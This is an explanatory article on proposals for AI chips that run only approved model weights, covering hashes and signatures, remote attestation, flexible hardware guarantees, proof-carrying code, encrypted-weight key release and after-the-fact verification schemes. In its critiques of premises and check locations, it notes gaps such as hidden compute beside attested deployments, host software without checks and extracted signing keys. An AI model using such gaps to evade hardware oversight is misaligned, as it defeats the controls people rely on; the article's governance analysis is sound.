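# AI chips that run only approved models: weight allowlists and remote attestation

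## What it means for a chip to run only approved models

A weight allowlist is a proposed safety control under which AI chips would run only models that a recognised authority had approved. Researchers and independent writers have put forward several versions, usually with the added requirement that a distant party be able to verify what a chip is running. No government or chipmaker appears to enforce such a rule today. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper sceptical of restricting access to models, notes that full governance built into chips is not yet available for most hardware. Similar mechanisms are already used for other purposes. According to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, hardware in Apple's iPhone stops people from installing unauthorised applications, and Google uses a hardware-based system to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

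### A model file, its hash and a signature

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. For example, a unit with weights 0.5 and −0.2 that receives the inputs 3 and 5 computes 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.5. It then passes the result on, usually after one more simple operation. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Inference means running the trained model on new input without changing the weights. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data. It changes the weights and so produces a new model from the old one, called a derivative.

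Large models have billions of weights, so running them at a useful speed requires an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed for computer graphics.

Suppose a company releases a model called Heron with eight billion weights, each stored in two bytes, so the file is 16 gigabytes. A hash function reduces that file to a short fingerprint called a hash, commonly 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even a single bit gives a very different one. With a good hash function, it is also impractical to construct a second file that has Heron's hash.

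An authority tests Heron, approves it, and computes a digital signature on its hash using a private key that only the authority holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and a successful check shows that the authority approved this file and that the file is unaltered. When somebody loads Heron, a chip that stores the public key can compute the hash of the weights it has received and check the signature against that hash. If the check succeeds, the chip runs the model. If a law firm fine-tunes Heron on Welsh contracts, the new file has a new hash and no signature, so the chip refuses to run it. The chip refuses a version fine-tuned to strip out Heron's safeguards for the same reason, and the hashes don't show which of the two versions is dangerous.

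All this assumes that the chip actually performs the check. Firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the chip, could skip it, so manufacturers sign firmware too, and a small fixed part of the chip verifies that signature at power-on. The scheme's security depends on this fixed part and on a secret key that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon, together called the root of trust. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a post written on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how the chip can then record and report what it is running. The chip hashes each piece of software as it loads and stores the result, called a measurement, in a protected register. In remote attestation, the chip signs its measurements with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer and sends the signed report to whoever requested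 it. The requester supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

Current products mostly attest to the contents of a trusted execution environment, which RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes as an isolated environment for sensitive computations. Data in it stay encrypted in memory except while the processor is working on them. An attestation report about Heron would identify the chip and the firmware it started with, and confirm that the weights it loaded have Heron's hash.

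### What counts as an allowlist

NIST's glossary defines an *allowlist* as a "documented list of specific elements that are allowed, per policy decision". Administrators have long used application allowlists, which NIST describes as lists of the applications authorised to be present or active on a machine. A chip-level weight allowlist applies the same idea to model weights. The accelerator itself enforces it, computing with a set of weights only if a recognised signing authority has approved them and has not withdrawn the approval.

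In the simplest version, the chip runs a model if and only if the hash of its weights is in the set of currently approved hashes. Instead of storing that set, the chip can store the approving authority's public key and a list of revoked approvals. It then accepts any weights that arrive with a valid signature from the authority, unless their approval has been revoked.

A blocklist, which NIST defines as a list of blocked elements, reverses the default, so the chip runs W unless H(W) is on the list. The default matters because changing even one bit of a file changes its hash. A banned file with one altered bit no longer matches the blocklist, so the chip runs it, whereas a chip with an allowlist refuses an approved file altered in the same way. People worried about dangerous models therefore prefer the allowlist, while people who modify models for ordinary reasons have reason to dislike it.

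The definition covers only a model's weights, not who uses them, for what purpose, or with what code. If Heron is approved, the chip will run it for a fraudster as well as for a hospital. Code can be checked separately. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for AI data centres, would have accelerators verify a signature on every piece of code before executing it, down to the small programs that carry out individual mathematical operations. This is stricter than what most data centres do, but a signed program for multiplying matrices will still multiply by whatever numbers it receives, including unapproved weights.

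Other proposed chip controls are easy to confuse with an allowlist. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what each would do with an unapproved model.

A chip with an off-switch would run any model, approved or not, as long as its licence was current, because the licence covers the chip rather than the model. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which blocks of circuitry inside the chip each generate a random number and need a licence issued for that number to work. The numbers are 128 bits long, so even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches an old licence is around 10⁻²⁵, which makes hoarding expired licences useless.

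A chip with a cap on computation would run an unapproved model until the allowance ran out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes licences that expire after a set amount of computation and, separately, limits on how many accelerators may connect to one another. It also describes location verification, in which servers at known places send the chip a challenge and estimate its distance from the delay in its reply. A chip restricted by location would run any model in a permitted country.

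Attestation alone also doesn't stop a chip from running an unapproved model. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document from the body that writes the internet's technical standards, divides the work among three parties: an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party decides what to do. In one of its examples, the relying party is a bank's system, which might refuse to deal with a machine not known to be in a good state. A chip with attestation but no allowlist would run the unapproved model and accurately report doing so, but only if someone asked. Proposals pair the two because outsiders have little reason to trust an allowlist they cannot verify.

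The reverse arrangement lets a model run only on approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on one such scheme from OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company. Its Weight Custody Manifest keeps a model encrypted until the customer's hardware attests that it meets the developer's conditions, at which point a key broker releases the decryption key. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers, though the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence on an ordinary computer. This scheme could prevent a thief who copied the encrypted Heron from running it. An allowlist would not stop a thief who had the weights in usable form, since the stolen file has the approved hash. But encryption can't restrict weights that a developer has already published unencrypted, which are the main concern of allowlist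 proposals. Both approaches share a weakness that Pogorelec describes, which is that a valid signature does not show whether the key behind it is still in its proper place or has been extracted by an attacker.

The most literal way to make a chip run only approved models would be to build the weights into its circuitry. Gloria Z considers this theoretically possible but unlikely to suit the industry, because each model would need its own manufacturing process and developers replace their models often. An allowlist is meant to impose a similar restriction on a chip that remains programmable.

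### Why open weights prompt the idea

A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on servers it controls, so it can screen requests, watch for misuse, cut off a customer, or repair a flaw for every user at once. It loses those powers when it releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues call such releases irreversible. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere and remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. In the same report, published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

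O'Gara and colleagues observe that people can copy data and algorithms and send them round the world, whereas hardware is physical, its owners can keep others from using it, and a handful of companies dominate the supply chain. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them would affect few other chips. The 2026 forum post *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* argues that however powerful open-weight models become, they will still need GPUs, so GPUs should not load them without a safety certificate.

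Some policy writers argue that the chip is not the only place left to act once a model's weights are published. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that people who want a banned model would have to download it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that the law can reach all of those. He is answering the objection that published weights spread worldwide within minutes and that a ban would bind only the law-abiding. He sees the real enforcement problem as companies, customers and data centres outside US jurisdiction. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly holds that export controls can work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

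MacCarthy is right about most users, because they depend on platforms and clouds. He is less convincing about someone who already has a copy of the weights on a private disk, owns the accelerators to run it, and is in a country that declines to help. No intermediary can block that use, so the chip is the last place where the weights could be stopped. The case for an allowlist is strongest in this situation, but this is also where it is hardest to get the right chips installed.

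### The argument in seven premises

Supporters want to show that a model the authority has refused will not run on enough hardware to do serious harm, and that the means of preventing it are acceptable to the world. Their argument needs seven premises. Some concern engineering and coverage, and if these are false, refused models will run anyway. Others concern trust, cost and consent. If those are false, the scheme might work as designed and still do more harm than good, or it might never get started.

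1. A chip can tell which weights it is given and prove it. Weights reach a chip as numbers in memory, alongside many other numbers. Under the scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the operator declares which memory locations or data packets will hold them, so something must catch a false declaration. The proof has to cover the whole chip as well. Gloria Z warns that an operator could attest to one compliant deployment while running another beside it, and estimates that a hidden 1 per cent of a 10,000-GPU data centre would perform 10²⁴ operations, a threshold in one draft treaty, in about 100 days.

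2. Approval can extend to harmless variants and exclude harmful ones. Heron for Welsh contracts and Heron without safeguards are both derivatives of an approved model, and a useful scheme must admit the one and refuse the other. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* falls back on letting only the original releases run, which avoids the problem by refusing both.

3. Limiting weights limits what the chip can do. An accelerator multiplies and adds, and data centres also use accelerators for work that involves no AI model. The premise holds only if people cannot get the forbidden behaviour out of approved weights, or out of a computation that the chip does not treat as a model.

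4. Someone can be trusted to sign and revoke. The forum post compares the signer to the certificate authorities that vouch for websites, and then concedes the difficulty: engineers know how to encrypt data reliably, but nobody has a conclusive test for whether a model is safe. The comparison is weaker still than that, because an ordinary web certificate mainly confirms who controls a domain name, and an honest-looking certificate can belong to a fraudulent shop.

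5. Legitimate modification and research survive at tolerable cost. Bengio and colleagues list what people do with open weights, from adapting models to neglected languages to drafting legal documents and hunting for flaws. One suggested concession would apply the rule only to very capable models. But an unfamiliar file carries no reliable label of its capability, so the chip would need some other ground for letting it through.

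6. Enough chips are covered. The forum post would put the check in new versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, and accepts that people could run large models on clusters of older GPUs at greater expense. How much coverage is enough depends on how little hardware a dangerous model needs.

7. States and owners accept it. Buyers would be paying for chips that can refuse their orders, and Nvidia would be restricting a product that sells very well without restrictions. Many of the most capable open-weight models come from China, whose government would have to accept somebody's list. O'Gara and colleagues see one possible inducement in hardware controls generally: a government confident that it could monitor how buyers use exported chips might feel less need to forbid the exports, though they add that the confidence might have to be extremely high.

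## Who has proposed such chips, and what each proposal asks for

In July 2023 Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on how to regulate AI. The *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* recommends steps a government could take soon, such as licensing providers, registering hardware and software, creating an agency, and withdrawing systems that misbehave. The chip proposal comes on the last page, after Russell concedes that his research agenda for safe AI would not stop people who set out to deploy an unsafe system. Open-source AI makes such deployment more likely, and he thought it "essentially impossible" to police the spread of software. But only a few producers can make high-end chips, in plants costing tens of billions of dollars, so he suggested that the hardware might check each piece of software before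 running it.

### Approval by signature and approval by proof

Russell's chip would at first check whether an authorised producer had signed the software, much as many web browsers already do. Later, software would come with a proof of its safety that the hardware could check efficiently. Users would move from what he calls type A machines, which run anything not known to be malicious, to type B machines, which "run nothing unless it's known to be safe". He said the switch would take a huge effort from governments, industry and users, and suggested that vendors could speed it up by making new versions of their products run only on type B machines.

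This goes further than a weight allowlist, since a type B machine would refuse an unsigned spreadsheet as well as an unsigned model. In the Heron example, an authority tests the model before signing it, whereas in Russell's starting version the producer signs and the authority decides only who may be a producer. A law firm approved as a producer could sign its own Welsh-contracts version of Heron and run it the same afternoon, but a careless or dishonest producer could also sign and run the version that has no safeguards.

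A proof would remove the need to trust the signer. Russell has in mind proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula set out in a 1997 paper. The recipient of the code states a rule in a formal language, and the supplier sends a proof that the code obeys it. A small program checks the proof step by step, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier. Suppose the rule is that a program must never write outside its own block of memory, and the program uses a loop to fill 100 slots, numbered 0 to 99. The proof would show that the counter starts at 0, rises by one each time and stops before 100, so every write lands inside the block. If somebody edits the loop to run to 200, the old proof no longer fits the program and the checker rejects it.

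Finding a proof can be very hard, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but checking one is easy. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point to a checker for Metamath, a formal system that can express most of mathematics. The checker is 300 lines of Python, and its running time is proportional to the proof's length. A program this small could plausibly be built into a chip.

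For an allowlist, this would be much better than signatures. The law firm could prove its version of Heron safe without applying to anyone for a signature, and nobody could prove the stripped version safe. A thief who stole a signing key would gain nothing. But someone would still have to write the rule that every chip enforces, so the power to decide what runs would pass from the signer to whoever writes the rule.

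Nobody has such a proof for a large language model. One obstacle is writing the rule. Russell told the senators that we don't know how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that pose an existential risk. Unlike "never writes outside its memory," which concerns only the machine, "never helps anyone build a weapon" depends on what the user already knows and does next. The other is that, according to Russell, people can examine the insides of these models but largely can't understand them. The program that runs Heron is mostly matrix multiplication, and a competent engineer could prove that it stays within its memory. But the same proof would hold for Heron without safeguards, because the two versions differ only in the numbers being multiplied.

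### What a proof-checking chip would refuse

In September 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed "provably compliant hardware", which can run only code that carries a proof that it meets the hardware's specification. Data-centre GPUs would run an AI program only if it had a safety certificate, and the law would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in this check. Society would set the standards, as it does for new medicines, but enforcement would be automatic. Formal rules called "provable meta-contracts" would govern changes to the standards, for instance by specifying a voting procedure. AI systems could write the code and the proofs, but not the proof checker.

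Tegmark and Omohundro propose checkpoints in other technologies as well as GPUs. In one scenario they discuss, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. The design software, the GPUs, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each have to receive a proof before operating. The requirement would apply first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, and then to GPUs and the factories that make them.

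Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect today's models to pass, because they consider the insides of language models "far too messy" for easy verification. They expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks. Instead, neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would rewrite these as ordinary code with proofs attached. A model might write out what it knows, or a second AI might extract the algorithm by studying the trained network. They concede that the first method could require an AI already at human level, which some researchers would consider too late. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectures that the fraction of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence.

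They also correctly expected AI to become good at finding proofs. But unlike a mathematical conjecture, the claim "this model is safe" has no precise statement.

Their argument for accepting the burden uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This is reasonable for a computer considered alone. However, the shortest proof might be far too long for anyone to find or store, and the harm would happen outside the computer, in a world that nobody has fully specified. The argument gives a reason to worry about unproven systems, but it doesn't show that useful systems with proofs can be built.

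Russell has continued to support the idea. An interview in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) describes chips that check whether software is safe as his best bet for preventing unsafe AI, though a challenging one. He discussed the idea again on 29 January 2026, in a webinar of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. According to Stellar Moments' summary, *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he said that a proof of compliance needs no central authority and would gradually drive out ordinary malware too. He had consulted hardware architects, security experts and specialists in formal methods, and found them "reasonably optimistic". He also suggested that training a black box with 10 trillion parameters may not be a workable way to build AI, because it doesn't support the guarantees people need.

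These two positions are consistent, but together they imply that a finished type B machine would refuse all language models, whether good or bad, open or closed, until somebody built a different kind of AI. For now, a chip can accept Heron and reject the stripped copy only by relying on somebody's signature.

### Rules that can change after the chip is sold

Another group of proposals does not fix in advance which rule the chip enforces. The *flex HEGs memo* (July 2024) describes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, and sets two requirements for them. Nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device. Decision-makers should also be able to change what the device checks without replacing the hardware, so a processor on the device would run general-purpose programs to decide whether a workload complies.

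*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) presents a design developed for ARIA, a British government research funder. Each accelerator would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, an auxiliary chip that monitors what goes in and out. The design broadens the concept and makes refusal optional. Users could verify claims they wished to prove or claims the authorities asked about, and the firmware could also enforce rules. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states might set those rules. They could limit the chip's location or the computation spent on training, require an unexpired licence, or require several governments to agree before a large training run.

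A weight allowlist could be one such set of rules, but Petrie and colleagues focus more on what they call controlled deployment. A model would leave the device only in encrypted form, and only specific other devices could decrypt it, with its safeguards in place. Like OPAQUE's manifest, this would not restrict weights already on the internet.

The device might have to install new firmware regularly, for example every three months, or the guarantee processor would block the chip. The interval would be adjustable. A government could therefore correct a bad rule without replacing any chips. But if the owner doesn't control the rules, an update could also make a chip that was bought to report on its workloads start refusing some of them within three months.

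*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Washington think tank IFP, explains why such designs involve new hardware. Cryptography alone could in theory verify some of the same claims, but IFP judges it still "egregiously expensive" for AI. IFP also considers software too easy to tamper with unless it runs on secure hardware.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the most direct description of an international allowlist, as one entry in the long catalogue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They suppose that nearly all the world's AI chips are under a governance authority and have tools such as flexHEGs installed. The chips could then run or train only models that an international authority had approved. They rate the feasibility of this as medium and estimate that it would take 2 to 6 years. They also rate provably safe AI as medium,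 but estimate 3 to 15 years. These estimates are rough, but it makes sense that the allowlist would come first, because an authority can sign a model long before anyone can prove it safe.

The entry doesn't explain how the authority would decide. Elsewhere in the catalogue, Scher and Thiergart say that an ideal agreement might depend on international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They use limits on training computation as a stand-in because the field doesn't understand safety well enough. For monitoring how a model is used, they think confining its weights to a few guarded data centres is more promising than an allowlist, but this is no longer possible once the weights are public.

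### Catching violations afterwards

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) includes an approved list but not chips that refuse to run unlisted models. The working paper, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in June 2026, considers a hypothetical agreement between rivals such as the United States and China. One sample rule would require every AI system to be on an approved list before deployment, including use inside the company that made it. The list would cover both models and scaffolding, which is the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out longer tasks. Systems might have to pass a standard set of evaluations to be listed.

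The system would check the operator's declared computations after they run, but would not stop an unapproved model from running. Simple devices on the data centre's cables would hash the traffic entering and leaving the servers and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator would keep the traffic itself. Later, the verifier would pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching records inside a secure facility on its own site. There, computers trusted by each side would repeat the declared computation. If the operator claims that Heron answered a certain request, running Heron again under the same conditions should give the same answer. A different answer could mean cheating or a hardware fault, and Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to investigate.

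The aim is to deter states from cheating secretly. A state will hold back if the probability of detection, multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught, exceeds its expected gain. Random checks can make detection very likely. If the verifier examines one workload in a thousand and a state runs 5,000 unapproved workloads, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. This assumes that all the state's unapproved workloads pass through monitored cables.

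Cankaya also disputes the premise behind flexHEGs and urges researchers to give very low priority to building accelerators that two rival states can both trust. Sabotage during manufacture can be almost invisible, even under an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. Petrie and colleagues want an open-source design and a supply chain monitored to everyone's satisfaction. That would help, but a GPU is vastly more complex than the devices that defeated the arms-control researchers, so Cankaya seems right to doubt that rivals would be satisfied soon.

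Operators could also add monitoring to existing data centres in weeks or months, at a target cost below 10 per cent of the hardware's and ideally below 1 per cent. But monitoring depends on an operator who has let inspectors in and fears exposure. Someone with a copy of the weights and a private stock of accelerators meets neither condition, so a chip that refuses unapproved models would still serve a purpose that monitoring can't.

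### Two allowlists with opposite aims

In August 2026, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* again applied the idea to ordinary graphics processors. Its fallback of running only original releases relies on developers generally releasing models with decent safeguards. This resembles the first stage of Russell's plan and has the same weakness, which is that a developer who releases a model with no safeguards would still get a certificate for it.

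A reader commenting on that post pointed to Verified Open weights, a scheme by the Substack writer andrekramermsc. Here too, advanced chips would compute a checksum of a model's weights before running it, but they would refuse any model whose weights were not public. Several parties, perhaps a quorum of three, would have to verify any further training, and the changes to the weights would also have to be published. The writer is concerned that a company or government could develop an AI in secret and use it to take power.

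Under this rule, the stripped version of Heron would run everywhere if somebody had posted it online, while a company's private model would run nowhere. The writer of the GPU post objected that closed models are in some ways safer, because their developers can spot misuse across many conversations. Another reader asked about the "huge risk" of public weights. andrekramermsc replied that the scheme could begin by confirming only that a running model is the one its developer published, and that public access need not mean equal access for everyone. That reply doesn't settle the objection, but the exchange shows that the same hardware check can be used to restrict either open or closed models.

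| Proposal | What the check examines | Who approves | Which hardware | Refuses or reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, at first | A producer's signature | Authorised software producers | Computers generally | Refuses |
| Russell, later | A proof of safety | No one case by case; someone writes the rule | Computers generally | Refuses |
| Tegmark and Omohundro | A proof that code meets a specification | No one case by case; society sets standards | All sufficiently powerful hardware | Refuses |
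| Petrie and colleagues | Whatever the current rules specify | Anyone from the owner to a quorum of states | AI chips with a guarantee processor | Reports; refusal optional |
| Scher and Thiergart | Whether the model has approval | An international authority | Nearly all AI chips | Refuses |
| Cankaya | Random samples of recorded work | The parties to an agreement | Monitored data centres | Reports afterwards |
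| *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* | A certificate for the weights | A body still to be chosen | GPUs using new versions of CUDA | Refuses |
| andrekramermsc | Whether the weights are public | No one for running; a quorum for training | Advanced chips | Refuses |

### How close any of this is

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 mechanisms from an engineer's perspective and rates their feasibility. None is a chip that runs only approved weights. The closest one already in use is an administrative control that lets cloud companies refuse to deploy unlicensed models. Hardware off-switches still need research and development, and no prototype exists for a scheme that requires several parties to sign before a training run begins.

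Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop full on-chip controls, and that these would take another 4 years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. The lower end of Scher and Thiergart's range therefore looks optimistic for a restriction that must reach nearly every AI chip in the world. Delay is also risky because the controls depend on a few firms making all the advanced chips, and Ansari thinks that concentration may not last much longer than development would take.

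The proposals also differ on how secure the chip must be. The *flex HEGs memo* requires a check that nobody can bypass. Ansari considers that unrealistic and would accept hardware that shows evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections. This may well be enough for a treaty between states, since an inspector who finds a broken seal can raise the alarm. But no inspector would see the broken seal on a smuggled GPU in a private basement, so that chip would need to meet the memo's standard or come close to it.

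The August 2026 post reports a detailed proof of concept that uses SEV-SNP, AMD's trusted execution environment, because Nvidia's CUDA is closed-source. According to Ansari, SEV-SNP attestation happens mainly on the central processor, not on the accelerator. The prototype can therefore test the logic of a certificate check, but a GPU that itself refuses uncertified weights is a further step. The builder is less concerned about the technical side than about why Nvidia, or the rest of the industry, would agree to it.

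## How a chip would check a model and report what it runs

Data-centre GPUs already have most of the parts a weight check needs. Nvidia's H100 loads only firmware that Nvidia has signed, holds a secret key that its owner can't read, and signs reports about its state. However, it does not hash the weights it receives and compare the result with a list of approved hashes.

### From power-on to a signed report

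Nvidia publishes only an outline of how the H100 starts in confidential-computing mode, and most of the firmware is closed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the process by intercepting what the driver, the host computer's software for operating the GPU, sends to the chip and comparing it with Nvidia's patents. A small security processor on the chip starts first. The driver sends it the firmware for another on-chip processor, which manages the rest of the GPU, and the security processor launches that firmware only if Nvidia's signature on it is valid. A separate unit appears to produce the attestation reports and to have sole access to the identity key that Nvidia burned into the chip during manufacture.

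The measurements build up alongside this. The hardware mixes the hash of each stage into the protected register by a fixed rule:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(stage))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. If the register starts at 0 and the chip loads firmware F and then program P, the register first holds H(0 ‖ H(F)) and then H(H(0 ‖ H(F)) ‖ H(P)). Software can add hashes to the register this way but can't set it to a chosen value, so a malicious program that loads late can't erase the record that it loaded.

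With an allowlist, the chip would also check the weights when they arrive. The host copies Heron's 16 gigabytes of weights into the accelerator's memory. The chip then cuts off the host's access to that memory, so the host can't replace the weights after the check. Next, the chip hashes the weights and checks the hash against the authority's signature and the list of revoked approvals. If everything passes, the chip adds the hash to its measurements and runs the model. Otherwise it clears the memory and refuses to run the model.

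The closest working example is *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), which modified the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A so that the chip verifies a model before running it. The design assumes the host is hostile. The model's provider encrypts the weights and the small programs that carry out each layer's arithmetic, and adds keyed checksums. The host copies these to the chip and gives the command to run. The chip then removes the host's access to the memory, checks that the programs are the right ones in the right order, decrypts the weights and runs the model. It stops if any check fails.

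The prototype ran Llama models with up to 13 billion weights and needed no new hardware. It verifies that the host hasn't altered what the provider sent, but any provider that has agreed a key with the chip can send any model. To enforce an allowlist, the firmware would also have to require the authority's signature, which is a small addition to a mechanism that already works. The prototype is the best evidence for the first half of premise 1, that a chip can identify which weights it has been given.

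Proving this to an outsider depends on the signed report that the chip returns with the verifier's random number. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI services, describes how a verifier checks such a report from an Nvidia GPU. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the signing key up to Nvidia and checks with an Nvidia service that none has been revoked. It then reads the driver and firmware versions and fetches Nvidia's reference values for them. If the measurements match those values, the verifier can conclude that the GPU is a genuine Nvidia product running known firmware in confidential mode, but the report does not identify the AI model.

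At present that information would have to come from the central processor (CPU). Nvidia's confidential mode works only with a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU keeps encrypted. In *C8s* (2026), an architecture for running many such machines, the CPU signs a digest of the machine's firmware, operating system and workload, with the GPU's own evidence attached. But the workload is often a general-purpose loader, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) points out that the same loader can serve many different models. A report on the loader would therefore be the same for Heron and the stripped version of Heron, unless the loader also hashes the weights and adds the result to the report.

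### Releasing a key instead of checking a list

Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic set out how an arrangement like OPAQUE's manifest would release the key to encrypted weights. It works in four steps:

1. Heron's developer encrypts the weights and puts the decryption key in a key management service, a system that holds keys and releases them only under set conditions.
2. The loader starts inside a trusted execution environment, creates a new pair of keys, and opens a secure connection to the service.
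3. The loader sends the service an attestation report that includes its new public key.
4. The service checks the report. If it approves of the hardware and the loader, it encrypts Heron's key with the loader's public key and sends it back.

Only the loader has the matching private key, so the machine's administrator can't use the reply. The arrangement also fails safely, because a chip that fails attestation has only 16 gigabytes of unreadable data, whereas a chip with an allowlist has to recognise a forbidden model and refuse it. The arrangement needs no cooperation from chips outside the scheme, provided that every copy of the weights is encrypted.

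The developer also has to decide where to run the key service. A cloud company's service is the most convenient, but an intruder who took over the developer's cloud account could change the conditions for releasing the key. Running the service on the developer's own machine avoids this, but building it securely and checking attestation reports correctly is hard. The key can also stay inside the trusted environment. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's recommendations effectively require this for the models most in need of protection from theft. Wherever the service runs, it can log every release, and the developer of a very risky model could keep it offline until someone needs the weights.

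The Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security jointly produced an early demonstration, described in *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023). A model's owner leased it to a customer, who ran it on the customer's own computers but could not read the weights. The owner could meter the customer's use and switch the model off. The institute said the demonstration was not necessarily ready to deploy, partly because it ran on Intel CPUs and was slow, and partly because some attacks on the hardware still needed countermeasures.

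### Where the check could sit

The easiest place to add a check is the driver or other software on the host, which has access to every file and instruction on its way to the accelerator. A check there needs no new parts and could be added to existing machines in an update. But the owner controls the host and, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, can run other software that has no check. A software check can therefore help a willing owner give evidence of what the machine runs, but it can't stop an owner from running unapproved models. The August 2026 proposal to put the check in CUDA would need GPU firmware that rejects every driver version without the check.

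Firmware is harder to replace, because the chip accepts only what the manufacturer has signed. Many devices also have rollback protection, which stops the owner from reinstalling an older version. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, some of which can reach all of the GPU's memory. A check running on one of those could read the weights wherever they came from. It would add little to the cost of each chip, and Huawei's example suggests that existing chips could receive it in an update. But only the manufacturer could write and sign the check, and outsiders would find it hard to audit inside a proprietary chip. An owner who never installed the update would also keep a GPU without the check.

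A guarantee processor, the auxiliary chip in the flexHEG proposals, would depend less on the accelerator's manufacturer. Depending on how engineers connect it, it could read the accelerator's memory, track the instructions it runs, monitor its network traffic or measure its power use. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would take about 1/192 of that chip's computing power. They roughly estimate that buyers might accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 per cent with strong political backing.

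Engineers might add a guarantee processor to existing servers through a spare expansion slot or by replacing the network card. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, because traffic between servers has to pass through it and data-centre companies already install their own. This approach suits large training runs better than small models. A small model such as Heron fits on a single accelerator and could be loaded from a local disk, so the processor would also have to read the accelerator's memory directly. Nvidia would have to change its confidential mode, which currently blocks other companies' devices from reading that memory.

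Building the processor into the accelerator would give better security but take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all the leading designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but by their estimate the built-in version would not have displaced older chips before about the end of 2028, even if manufacturers had started work when the report appeared in April 2025.

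The most restrictive option is a secure weight module. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a sealed device that stores a model's weights and does all the computing with them. It would have no operating system or general-purpose instructions, only a narrow interface for inputs and outputs. In one design, the weights are stored in write-once memory, and fixed pathways keep them from leaking out. The module would have access to all the relevant computation, and because it is simpler than a GPU, engineers might be able to prove some of its security properties mathematically.

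Gekker and colleagues aim to keep the module's performance loss below 10 per cent and expect it to be several years from production. An update could not turn an existing GPU into one. They designed it to prevent theft, so it would protect any weights loaded into it, approved or not. To enforce an allowlist, it would have to check the authority's signature before writing the weights to its memory. It would be useless for most training, so data centres would still need ordinary accelerators.

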